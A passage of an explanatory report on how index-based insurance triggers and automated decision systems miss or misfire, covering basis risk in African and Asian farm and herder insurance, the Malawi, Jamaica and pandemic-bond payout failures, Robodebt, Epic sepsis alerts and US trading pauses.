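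For *Basis Risk and Low Demand for Weather Index Insurance* (2021), Kodama, Miura and Sakurai used rain gauges on the fields of 48 maize-growing households in Zambia for five rainy seasons. They defined a drought as less than 280 mm of rain on the field in January and February, when maize flowers, and estimated that the average field had a 13 percent chance of one each year. They sold the households a rainfall policy for three years and changed its index each year. For each version, the share of droughts it would miss is the chance of a drought without a payout divided by 13 percent.

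| Season | Rain that triggered drought payments | Weather station | Chance of an unpaid drought | Share of droughts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | Whole rainy season | Choma, 35–55 km away | 7.8% | 60% |
| 2012–13 | January and February | Choma, 35–55 km away | 6.0% | 46% |
| 2013–14 | November and December | Malima, much closer | 9.4% | 72% |

The third policy used the closest station but had the most misses. It measured rain in November and December because farmers had asked for cover at planting time, but those were the wrong months, and it did worse than a policy that measured the right months with a more distant gauge. On these averages, the third policy fails Clarke's test even at a premium multiple of 1, because 0.094 is greater than 0.130 × (1 − 1/3), or 0.087. The calculation is a little harsh because it ignores the policy's flood cover. The estimates also rest on only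 five seasons of rain per field and an assumption about how rainfall varies from year to year.

### Do farmers pay for fewer misses?

If farmers avoid index insurance because it misses losses, more of them should buy it when the index is more accurate. Hill, Robles and Ceballos (2013), in *Demand for Weather Hedges in India*, tested this with an insurance company in the state of Madhya Pradesh. They offered rainfall policies in 72 villages, installed three new weather stations at randomly chosen sites and gave out random discounts. The average distance to the weather station was 5 km for villages served by a new station and 10 km for the others.

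Doubling the distance to the station reduced demand by 20 percent. A 10 percent discount raised the share of households that bought by 1.3 percentage points, about a fifth of the average share. Farmers within 5 km of a station were four times as sensitive to price as those more than 12 km away, which suggests that a discount does little to increase demand when farmers do not expect the policy to work.

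Even so, only 6.8 percent of the sampled households bought cover in 2011 and 4.0 percent in 2012. Ceballos reports that the effect of the new stations shrank in the second year. Payouts had a more lasting effect, and households that bought a policy and received a payout in 2011 were about 7 percentage points more likely to buy in 2012. Farmers may learn more from one payment than from their distance to a weather station, which is awkward for an insurer who wants customers to judge the index by its accuracy.

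*Demand for Crop Insurance*, a preliminary draft by Baylis, Naeem and Zappalà (2025), reports an experiment in Pakistan that put a price on the mismatch. It draws on interviews with about 2,000 farm households in 101 villages in Punjab. Each farmer considered three policies with the same maximum payment. One depended on the average yield in the district, one on the average in the subdistrict, and one on the yield of the farmer's own plot. Using the farmer's own yield removes nearly all the basis risk.

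Farmers would pay about 10 percent less for the coarser index. The draft's summary gives this as the difference between the individual and district policies, but its main text derives a similar figure for the smaller step from subdistrict to district. Before statistical adjustment, demand for the three policies looked much the same. About 39 percent of farmers wanted insurance only if it was free, and another 10 percent refused it even then. The choices were hypothetical, so farmers had little reason to think hard about the differences between policies. Those who said they knew what insurance was responded more strongly to the size of the area.

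In Zambia, where farmers spent real money on the insurance, Kodama and colleagues compared each household's purchases across the three versions of the policy. They estimated that cutting the chance of a drought with no payout by 5 percentage points would raise purchases by 32 to 38 percent. Because the households had insured so little, this would increase the share of expected losses covered by only 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points. In the best year, coverage would rise from 8.8 to 11.5 percent. Kodama and colleagues concluded that minimising basis risk would cost more than it was worth.

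That conclusion goes further than the evidence from 48 households. Kodama and colleagues assumed that reducing misses would be expensive but did not estimate the cost. The amount of cover farmers buy is also an incomplete measure of the benefit, because a family that buys the same amount of a more reliable policy is still better protected. Some improvements are cheap. Between the first and second years, changing the months in which the policy measured rain cut the estimated share of droughts missed from 60 to 46 percent, with no new weather station.

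Help from other people may be one reason farmers tolerate missed payouts. J-PAL describes a trial in 63 Indian villages that examined how mutual support within sub-castes affects demand for rainfall insurance. Mobarak and Rosenzweig, the economists who ran it, argued that such support can make up for a missed payout. It suits individual losses, since a neighbour whose animals survived can help. In Zambia, however, the number of people a household could turn to in hard times did not predict how much insurance it bought.

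Evidence from the three countries suggests that misses reduce demand, but that removing them would not be enough to make index insurance popular. Price, lack of trust and a shortage of cash at planting time would still deter buyers. Low demand is also a poor measure of harm, because people can decline a policy that would help them.

### Gains despite the misses

The strongest evidence of a benefit comes from the same livestock policy that was wrong in 12 of 32 cases. In *Long-run Effects of Catastrophic Drought Insurance*, Barrett, Jensen and colleagues (2024) followed up herders in Kenya and Ethiopia about ten years after the policy went on sale. Researchers had given discount coupons to randomly chosen households between 2010 and 2015, so comparing the later outcomes of households with more and fewer coupons can show the insurance's effects.

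In uninsured households, 12 percent of members had completed the schooling expected for their age, compared with an estimated 28 percent in households that bought insurance because of the coupons. Insured households had also moved from goats towards camels and cattle. The two changes are probably connected. Children herd small animals far more often than large ones, so a family with fewer goats has less reason to keep a child out of school. The gains in schooling were concentrated among boys, who do most of that herding.

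There was no detectable change in cash income or in the total value of productive assets. Earlier studies had found that the insurance raised income and reduced distress sales of animals, but those effects disappeared after ten years. The schooling estimate also became less precise in some checks for effects spreading between neighbours.

According to Barrett and colleagues, the lasting effects came from having cover, not from receiving payouts. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the policy's poor accuracy, because families changed what they did before any drought tested the index. A camel or cow is worth $120 to $250 and a goat about $10, so a family that switches to large animals because it feels insured has more to lose from each death if the policy fails to pay. Barrett and colleagues could not rule out another explanation for the switch, that families sold goats to pay the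 premium.

Comparing insured with uninsured households also doesn't show whether the money could have done more good in another form. *Cash transfers and index insurance* (Jensen, Barrett and Mude, 2017) compares the policy with a cash transfer programme that served the same population at the same time, and finds that both helped. *To What Extent Does Catastrophic Drought Insurance Promote Climate Resilience?* (Jensen, Morsink and Schenkel, 2026) registers a study of whether the insurance does long-term harm by drawing families further into livestock and away from livelihoods that would withstand a harsher climate.

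Payouts can help, especially if they come early. Laursen's *How Kenya's herders got their livestock insured* describes Mohamed Dahir, a herder in Isiolo County who feared that a drought would kill 40 percent of his 400 sheep and goats. The policy paid him 50,000 Kenyan shillings (about £370) before the worst of the drought. He bought hay from distant counties and saved 95 percent of the herd. One herder's story cannot show how often this happens, but it illustrates the policy's current purpose. According to the Financial Protection Forum's *Pilot to Scale*, the payments are now meant to help keep animals alive as well as compensate for deaths.

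An early payment can keep animals alive, so a payout without heavy losses should not automatically be counted as an error. To tell whether the payout was needed, an evaluator has to estimate how many animals would have died without the money, which cannot be determined from the number of deaths alone.

### The losses that nobody records

Most schemes cannot calculate even the simple miss rate. An insurer needs the history of the index to set a premium and the current reading to decide a payout, but it never needs to know what a policyholder lost. As Jensen and colleagues point out, the insurer also has little financial reason to check, because a miss costs it nothing until customers leave. In 2015 they could find no earlier pilot that had compared insured people's actual losses with the index.

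The exceptions depended on somebody else collecting the data. In India, yield records existed because the older insurance scheme paid according to yields. In Zambia, the gauges were already in the fields for a research project, and in Kenya, research grants paid for the household survey. Clarke and colleagues found that Indian insurers had tried many kinds of index, some very complicated, with hardly any statistical analysis of which tracked harvests best. Farmers had even less information and were unlikely to know what their policy would have paid in recent years.

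Schemes can easily report how much they paid and how quickly. According to the Financial Protection Forum, insurance paid $9.0 million to herders in Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia after the failed rains of late 2025, and the money arrived within three weeks of the index calculation. Herders said they spent it on fodder and medicine. Calculating a miss rate would also require a count of the insured herders who lost their animals and received nothing.

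The Kenyan estimates of 63 and 69 percent are out of date. They come from 736 households between 2009 and 2012, and the insurers replaced the version of the contract then in use in August 2013. By December 2022, more than 500,000 households in three countries had held the livestock policy.

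## What went wrong in Malawi, Jamaica and the pandemic bonds?

When an index policy fails a farmer, there may be no record of it. A failure is harder to overlook when a government holds the policy, because officials count hungry people and damaged buildings after a disaster whether or not a payment is due. Three such schemes drew heavy criticism between 2016 and 2024, each for a different fault. The model behind Malawi's drought policy used an outdated assumption about maize. Jamaica's hurricane bond had a cliff-edge threshold, where a tiny change in the index moves the payout from nothing to $45 million. The World Bank's pandemic bonds had conditions that an outbreak could meet only after it had spread.

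### Malawi and the 90-day maize

Malawi's first national drought contracts failed because they relied on an average. With British and World Bank support, the government bought cover under a four-year scheme that would pay if a national drought index crossed a threshold. The contracts never paid despite droughts, according to *The wrong model for resilience*, Reeves's 2017 report for the charity ActionAid. Each time, good rain in one region offset the drought in another. If a third of a country gets half its normal rain and the rest gets 10 percent more than normal, the national average is still 90 percent of normal.

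In 2015 the government tried again and paid $4.7 million to African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that insures governments through an affiliated company. The index this time was an estimate of how many people a drought had affected. A computer model called Africa RiskView produced it in four steps:

1. Estimate the rainfall in each ten-day period from satellite data.
2. Compare the rain with the water that a chosen type of maize needs as it grows, and compare the result with recent seasons.
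3. Where the season was unusually dry, use population data to estimate how many people it affected.
4. Convert that number into the cost of helping them.

The trigger was 1.39 million people, or a cost of $58.58 million. Above that level, by Reeves's calculation, the policy paid roughly

payment = 27% × (modelled cost − $58.58 million), up to $30 million

The rains failed, and in April 2016 Malawi's president declared an emergency. In May a committee that included UN agencies estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The model put the number affected at 20,594, about 1.5 percent of the trigger level, so the policy paid nothing. The model also placed all of those people in two central districts, although field studies had found the worst hunger in the south.

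The largest error was in the second step. The model was set up for local maize, which takes 120 to 140 days to mature, but researchers at a university in Lilongwe found that about 60 percent of the maize was a hybrid that matures in 90 days. Late rain can help a slow-growing plant recover from a dry spell, but it comes too late for a fast-growing one, so the model counted rain that most of the crop could not use. With the hybrid in the model, the estimate rose to about 2 million people and the policy required a payout of $8.1 million.

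African Risk Capacity suggested in an internal analysis, which Reeves cites, that the mistake may have come from focusing on making the model reproduce past droughts. Farmers had since changed what they planted, so a good fit to past droughts did not reveal the problem.

The two sides disagree about who corrected this. In its reply to ActionAid, African Risk Capacity says it recognised the discrepancy immediately, began a technical review and commissioned the household survey itself. A senior Malawian official told Reeves that the agency had refused to review the decision and the government had to take its case to the board. Newspapers and charities had meanwhile taken up the story. African Risk Capacity also denies that anyone negotiated the payment, which it says was "parametrically triggered" once the data were correct.

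On either account, people who knew about the hunger had to challenge the trigger's result, and the contract contained no procedure for doing so. They could make their case because a separate survey had measured the target outcome. An insurer that reopens its index after the event also makes its payouts less predictable, and the German government, one of the agency's funders, said publicly that the case must not become a precedent for negotiating payouts.

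The correction took most of a year. Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May 2016 so that food distribution could start by August. The money arrived in January 2017 and covered about 2 percent of the response's estimated $395 million cost.

African Risk Capacity describes the corrected estimate as in line with the drought's actual effect on food security. This is hard to reconcile with the gap between that estimate, 2 million people, and the committee's count of 6.5 million. Some of the gap comes from the choice of target outcome. The committee counted everyone who was short of food, while the model was meant to isolate the effect of one season's drought. It left out people whom the previous year's floods had already weakened, and people who could not afford maize after the price rose. Reeves points out that this makes the insurance least useful when people are most vulnerable.

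The benchmark for a normal season probably lowered the count too. The model compared the 2015–16 season with the median of the previous five, most of which had been drier than the long-run average. By that standard, only two districts had unusually little rain. A run of dry years makes the next dry year look normal, just when families have used up their reserves. The agency's own analysts also listed doubtful assumptions about sowing dates, soil and temperature. They thought the resulting errors usually cancel out but had all pushed in the same direction in Malawi.

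Reeves also argues that the policy would have been a poor purchase even with an accurate model. Reeves bases this on a cost-benefit analysis that the economists Clarke and Hill did at the agency's request. They found that at a premium multiple of 1.5, cover that pays more often than once in six years is worth less than giving the premium money to the government, and Malawi's policy was meant to pay once in five years.

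African Risk Capacity objects that its critics judged the whole scheme by one season in one country. After the 2014 drought in the Sahel, it paid $26.3 million to Senegal, Niger and Mauritania, which had paid $8 million in premiums, and it reports that the model's estimates there closely matched what happened. It also says that many governments cannot afford to set money aside, and that a shared pool needs less capital than separate national funds. The Sahel payouts show that the model can detect a drought, but three successes do not show how often it misses one. The agency now does extra checks on each country's inputs before it finalises the model. Malawi did not renew its policy for the following season.

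### Jamaica's 19 boxes

The argument over Jamaica's catastrophe bond is about what it was for and how abruptly it pays. No one has found a comparable error in it.

Jamaica's first catastrophe bond, issued in 2021, was the first anywhere to use a grid trigger for tropical cyclones, according to the World Bank's *Case Study Jamaica Cat Bond*. Its designers divided Jamaica and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes and gave each box an air pressure threshold. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) explains that a payout is due when a storm's track crosses a box while the storm's central pressure is below that box's threshold. Lower pressure usually means stronger wind. The track and pressure data come from the US National Hurricane Center.

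A second bond replaced the first in 2024 and provided $150 million of cover. According to Artemis, a news service for the catastrophe bond market, the payout started at 30 percent of the principal, or $45 million, and rose to 100 percent for the most intense storms.

Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024. It crossed six of the 19 boxes, but its pressure was not low enough in any of them, according to Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Dodge Losses After Beryl Hits Jamaica* (2024). The bond paid nothing, although the government had declared the whole island a disaster area.

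Estimates differ on how close Hurricane Beryl came to triggering Jamaica's bond. Meenan's *Hurricane Beryl*, an analysis for the Centre for Disaster Protection, calculates that the bond would have paid out if the storm had passed 15 kilometres further north or if its pressure had been 10 millibars lower. Robert Muir-Wood of the risk modelling firm Moody's told Fortune, in *Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond*, that the pressure was only one or two millibars too high. The thresholds in Artemis' early analysis, *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, fit Meenan's estimate better. It put the storm's pressure near the coast at 959 millibars, while the most easily triggered box on its path required 950 or lower. The nearest box off the path had a threshold of 960, so the same storm would have triggered a payout there.

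Jamaica gets nothing if the pressure in the first box is 951 millibars and at least $45 million if it is 950, although no one on the ground could tell the two storms apart. Some storms will fall just short of the threshold wherever the designers put it.

Critics argued that the terms favoured investors. CVF-V20's *Insights Financial Protection* (2024), written for a group of climate-vulnerable countries, called for looser trigger conditions. The Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* points out that damaging storms in 2021 and 2022 did not trigger the earlier bond either. Jwala Rambarran, a former governor of Trinidad and Tobago's central bank who co-wrote the V20 document, complained to Fortune of "a one-way street" on which investors always collect.

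World Bank officials replied that the bond is for extreme events. Michael Bennett, who runs the treasury's derivatives team, told Fortune that the parameter "isn't the fine print, it is the print." A colleague added that a bond that paid more often would cost more. Within days of the storm, Jamaica's finance minister similarly described the bond as protection against a Category 5 or very intense Category 4 hurricane making landfall, in the Ministry of Finance's *Update on the disaster risk financing instruments* (2024). Beryl did not make landfall in Jamaica.

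Meenan argues on three grounds that Beryl was not a case of basis risk. The first is severity. Modellers had estimated a 2.34 percent chance of a payout each year, or about once in 42 years. Beryl was roughly the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years relative to the size of the economy, which suggests that storms this damaging come about once in five years, although 25 years is a short record. The second is that the government had not expected a payout. This is weaker evidence, because the minister who said this was speaking after the storm about a bond that Jamaica had bought with its own money.

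The third ground is that other layers of finance were enough. Meenan estimates the government's costs at $85 million to $200 million. Jamaica had two reserve funds holding 4.5 billion Jamaican dollars (a little under US$30 million), received $26.9 million from a Caribbean insurance pool and could have borrowed up to $207 million on a line of credit arranged in advance. The reserves and insurance together came to less than $60 million, so at least $25 million had to come from the ordinary budget or from loans that must be repaid. The layers gave the government access to enough cash but did not cover its full loss.

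As with Angela's drought policy, whether Beryl was a miss depends on the target outcome. If the bond was meant only for disasters that come once in several decades, paying nothing was correct. By that standard, a storm like Beryl on a track 15 kilometres further north might well have triggered a needless payout. Critics would hardly have complained, but Jamaica pays for every such payout through its premium.

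Hurricane Melissa provided a clearer test in October 2025, when it struck Jamaica directly. Nine days after landfall, the firm that calculates payouts confirmed that the country was due the full $150 million. According to the World Bank (2025), the calculation used only the storm's path and central pressure. The actuary Xuan You writes in *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* that Jamaica had the money by December. Investors lost everything they had put into the bond.

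The trigger worked, but the bond covered little of the damage. The World Bank (2025) put Melissa's physical damage at $8.8 billion, or 41 percent of Jamaica's GDP in 2024. The $150 million payout was 1.7 percent of that, and much of the rest fell on households and businesses that the bond did not insure.

Jamaica bought more cover in May 2026. The new bond provides $200 million over four hurricane seasons and pays investors a risk margin of 6.75 percent a year, according to the World Bank (2026). The modelled chance of a payout is 3.86 percent a year, or about once in 26 years. That is higher than for the 2024 bond, but a different firm did the modelling, so some of the increase may come from the change in modelling rather than from looser terms.

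Investors expect to lose 2.48 percent a year, which makes the premium multiple about 2.7. That is well above the limit of 1.75 for Clarke's maize policies, but this bond's trigger is much rarer. With equal payouts, the bond would fail Clarke's test only if it paid in fewer than about one in ten of the disasters it is meant to cover. The World Bank's defence is therefore sound but limited. We should expect a high price and long periods without a payout from good cover against extreme events, but we would see them from bad cover too.

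### Pandemic bonds and the twelve-week wait

The World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after donors had been slow to pay for the response to Ebola in West Africa. According to Euromoney's *Saving the world, one bond at a time*, the Bank estimated that such a facility could have released about $100 million by July 2014, a few months after the first reports of the outbreak. The facility's stated purpose, quoted in *The devil's in the detail*, was to fund the response to large outbreaks in the poorest countries and prevent them "from reaching pandemic proportions".

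The facility had a cash window, from which a committee could release donors' money, and an automatic insurance window. The insurance window held up to $425 million, from $320 million of bonds and $105 million of swaps, which are contracts that transfer the same risk without a bond. Investors would lose their money to the facility if an outbreak met the trigger conditions.

The bonds' first serious test was an Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. By that December, confirmed deaths had passed the level for a 30 percent payout on the $95 million of bonds that covered Ebola, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*. By June 2019 there were almost 1,400 confirmed deaths, enough for a 60 percent payout. The bonds still paid nothing because, as Bennett told the journalist Karin Strohecker, the terms also required a set number of cases or deaths in more than one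 country. The virus had reached Uganda by that June, but the outbreak never met all the conditions.

The facility did pay for Ebola, though some accounts leave this out. The money came from its cash window, which depended on people's judgement, and not from the automatic part. The cash window provided $11.4 million for an earlier outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for this one in 2019, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020).

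Economist Olga Jonas (2019), in *Pandemic bonds*, argued that the scheme had drained potential resources from Congo. Jonas also wrote that its designers had made a payout less likely in order to attract investors. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* quotes that line and agrees that this bond was badly designed, though it defends the wider market. Only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the insurance conditions, according to *Consider inequality*. That is close to the frequency priced into the bonds, since Artemis lists a 9.44 percent yearly chance of a payout for the riskier class. But the money was meant to help contain an outbreak within one country, and it became available only after the outbreak had spread to others.

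COVID-19 did trigger the bonds. The World Bank lists these conditions for a coronavirus:

- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- at least 250 cases in a rolling total
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20 percent of cases
- exponential growth of cases in the eligible countries

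All of them had to hold at once. The dates show how long each one took.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Start of the outbreak |
| 27 February 2020 | Iran reports 26 deaths, so a second country has passed 20 |
| 24 March | Twelve weeks have passed |
| 9 April | News that the first growth test has failed |
| 17 April | The second growth test succeeds and triggers the payout |
| 27 April | The facility allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries |
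| 30 September | The last of the money has reached them |

By the end of February, the outbreak had passed the thresholds for cases, deaths and (on Iran's own figures) international spread. The waiting period and the growth test added another seven weeks. No outbreak, however severe, could have triggered a payout in its first twelve weeks.

The growth test was slow because it needed two weeks of data and a few more days for the report. It may also have repeated the mistake in Malawi's first contracts. China was one of the eligible countries, and its cases were falling by March. Artemis suggests that this could explain why the first test found no growth across the group. If so, China's success in controlling the virus delayed the money for the 64 other countries.

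The World Bank points out that the world's poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, 0.62 percent of the global total, when the bonds paid. On that view, the money came early for the people it was meant to help. But reported cases depend on testing. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) observe in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* that the countries most in need of such a payout often have the least laboratory capacity to confirm cases, so a low count there is weak evidence that the virus was rare. The payout also came too late to prevent a pandemic.

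Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums for the insurance, and the poorest countries received $195.84 million. Meenan notes in *The future of pandemic financing* that the payout was larger than all the public money in the facility. But a profit from one pandemic in a three-year contract is mostly luck, and it doesn't measure how much more the same money could have done if it had arrived in January or February. The World Bank did not renew the cover when it expired in July 2020, and it closed the facility in April 2021.

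An earlier trigger would have been less reliable. Madhav and colleagues explain that money does the most good when an outbreak is small, but case counts are least reliable then, so an early trigger is more likely to fire for an outbreak that would have died out. They argue that the right moment depends on what the money is for. A trigger that waits for certainty can help pay for hospital care and slow the spread, but it is a poor way to pay for containment.

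### Three faults and how to find them

Each fault requires a different check. Comparing a model's inputs with current conditions reveals an outdated assumption, as the household survey did in Malawi. Testing the model on old droughts can miss it, because the assumption may have been true at the time.

We can find a cliff edge by changing the index slightly and recalculating the payment. Malawi's policy had no cliff edge at its trigger. At 1.4 million people, just above the trigger, it would have paid only about $110,000, so a small error near the threshold would have cost little. The actual error mattered because it was enormous. Jamaica's bond does have a cliff edge, which neither perfect pressure readings nor up-to-date data would remove.

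A count of misses does not capture delay. COVID-19 counts as a match because there was a pandemic and the bonds paid. To measure delay, an evaluator has to compare the payment date with the last date when the money could still have changed the outcome. This comparison matters most for triggers that combine several conditions. Each added condition may prevent some needless firings, but the trigger cannot fire until the slowest one is met.

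The faults can also occur together. The pandemic bonds had a cliff edge as well as a delay, because a second country counted only if it had at least 20 deaths. The bonds' terms required a wait, whereas Malawi's money was late because people had to find and correct a mistake. Faster calculation would have shortened the bonds' delay only slightly. A procedure for challenging the result, agreed before the season began, might have removed much of Malawi's delay.

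## What happens when automated decisions in welfare, medicine and finance act on an index?

When an insurance policy pays out needlessly, the policyholder at least gets money. When an automated system in a government department, hospital or stock exchange acts needlessly, it may send someone a false bill, interrupt a nurse or stop people from trading. The table describes four such systems, two of which use machine learning (software that learns its rules from data).

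| System | Index | Automatic action | Target outcome | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | A year's income, spread evenly | Debt notice | Overpaid benefits | Fixed arithmetic |
| Epic sepsis alerts, US hospitals | Risk score from 0 to 100 | Alert to staff | Sepsis | Machine learning |
| Trading pauses, US exchanges | Gap between a price and a reference price | Pause in trading | Disorderly trading | Fixed rule |
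| AI acne prescriptions, Utah | Number of patients treated | Lighter review by physicians | Harmful prescriptions | Fixed count, applied to an AI system |

### Robodebt and the evenly spread year

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11. The scheme spread a person's income for a whole tax year evenly across the fortnights. According to Professor Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for a royal commission, the department then compared this average with the income that people had reported while on benefits, and treated the difference as a sign of overpayment (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*).

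An invented example with simplified rules shows how this creates a false debt. A student receives $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150. She studies for 13 fortnights and earns nothing. She then stops claiming and works for 13 fortnights, earning $2,000 in each and $26,000 for the year.

| | Her actual fortnights on benefit | The same fortnights after averaging |
|---|---|---|
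| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $425 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $75 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,525 |

A student who reported her income honestly gets a bill for $5,525, even though the annual total is correct. The total is accurate but measures the wrong thing, just as a season's rainfall total can hide a dry spell.

Averaging can also miss an overpayment. Suppose a man claims benefits all year and hides earnings of $900 in each of four fortnights. He is overpaid $1,500, but his earnings average $138 a fortnight over the year, which is below the $150 limit, so the calculation shows no debt.

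The method works for people whose earnings are steady all year. In an article for Austaxpolicy, Whiteford points out that earnings are unlikely to be steady for people without standard full-time hours, and for students in particular, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A student who graduates in December and starts work in January spends the first half of the Australian tax year studying and the second half working.

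From July 2015 to November 2019, the robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That averages at most about A$4,300 each. These figures don't give an error rate, because the debts were unlawful due to how the department calculated them, and some of these people may really have received too much. Averaged income alone could not show which ones.

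The royal commission, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. In its preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commission called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's findings that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

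The scheme already faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, and tribunals repeatedly ruled against it. But a successful appeal can cancel one person's debt while the same calculation keeps producing others, and the department used averages as sole proof until November 2019. Malawi's government, by contrast, could take its dispute over the drought model to the insurer's board because it was a large customer with a single large claim.

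The department also had less reason than an insurer to look for this kind of error, because a needless payout costs an insurer money, whereas a false debt brings in revenue if the recipient pays it. SBS reported that Holmes thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and recommended higher welfare payments instead. The 57 recommendations also included a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

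### Sepsis alerts that are mostly wrong and still informative

Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. When the score crosses a level set by the hospital, the software alerts staff.

The first version performed unevenly in early external tests. These tests measured its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. The results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the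 alert may have given staff no new information.

The second version, released in 2022, is a more flexible kind of machine-learning model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. To compare the health systems, they set each one's threshold at the score that would catch 60 percent of the sepsis cases.

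| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Second rate ÷ first rate | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Between 74 and 87 percent of the flagged visits were false alarms, compared with 86 to 93 percent for the first version on the same visits. The alert thresholds also differ widely. A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not in the other three systems, so the score means little until a hospital has compared it with its own patients' outcomes.

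The fourth row is the ratio from Clarke's model, which measures how much more often a trigger fires when the harm occurs than it does overall. It was about 1.4 for the 270 Indian rainfall policies. The sepsis score has a much higher ratio, partly because it flags only 5 to 19 percent of visits, while those policies made a significant payment in 36 percent of years. Most of the sepsis alerts are still wrong because sepsis is rare. An alert that raises the estimated chance of sepsis from 1.8 to 20 percent is useful as long as nobody treats it as a diagnosis.

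The researchers chose the 40 percent miss rate, and it leaves out some patients. The developer advises against using the model's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. If we count them as misses, the alerts caught 42 percent of cases in Michigan and 54 percent at Emory. Delay matters because each extra hour before treatment is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

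Needless alerts take up staff time. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. If every alert is counted, a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number but does not make the remaining ones more accurate. Each alert only prompts a person to look at a patient, so a false one wastes a few minutes. A system that started treatment automatically at the same threshold would treat three to seven patients without sepsis for each one who had it.

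The study's definition of sepsis also depends on what doctors do, because a case counted only if someone ordered a culture and gave the patient antibiotics. If both the model and the doctors overlooked a patient's sepsis, the study would not count it as a miss. An alert might also prompt the orders that make a patient a recorded case, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. They did not measure whether the alerts reduced deaths.

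By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction tools did worse in hospitals than the company had reported. A hospital that relied on the company's figures could therefore underestimate its missed cases and false alarms.

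### A price that looked wrong because the reference was wrong

An automatic pause in trading changes the market it responds to, whereas a sepsis alert does not make anyone ill. US exchanges use a mechanism called limit up-limit down, adopted after a sudden crash in 2010. According to the *Investor Bulletin* of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, this mechanism blocks trades when the price of a single security makes a large, sudden move. The exchanges pause trading if the price stays at the edge of a permitted band around a reference price.

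The price move is a proxy for disorder, in which a security's price stops reflecting its value because too few people are willing to trade. Prices can also fall fast in an orderly market, when bad news convinces traders that shares are worth less.

On 24 August 2015, US markets opened sharply lower during a worldwide sell-off, and the mechanism halted trading 1,278 times. According to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, which reports the SEC's preliminary findings, all of these halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* gives an estimate of more than 1,000 halts in such funds, or about 85 percent of the day's total, which would leave the rest in ordinary shares.

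Funds are a useful test case because we can compare a fund's price with the value of the shares it holds. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, told an investor committee that some funds traded far below that value on August 24, 2015. Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that the pauses in funds came from a spike in trading while the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew. So there was real disorder, and many of the pauses probably coincided with it.

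Other halts came from a fault in the index. According to the exchanges' analysis, which the SEC cites, most halts were in securities that had not traded in the opening auction. For these, the exchanges used the midpoint between the opening bid and offer as the first reference price, which was often skewed.

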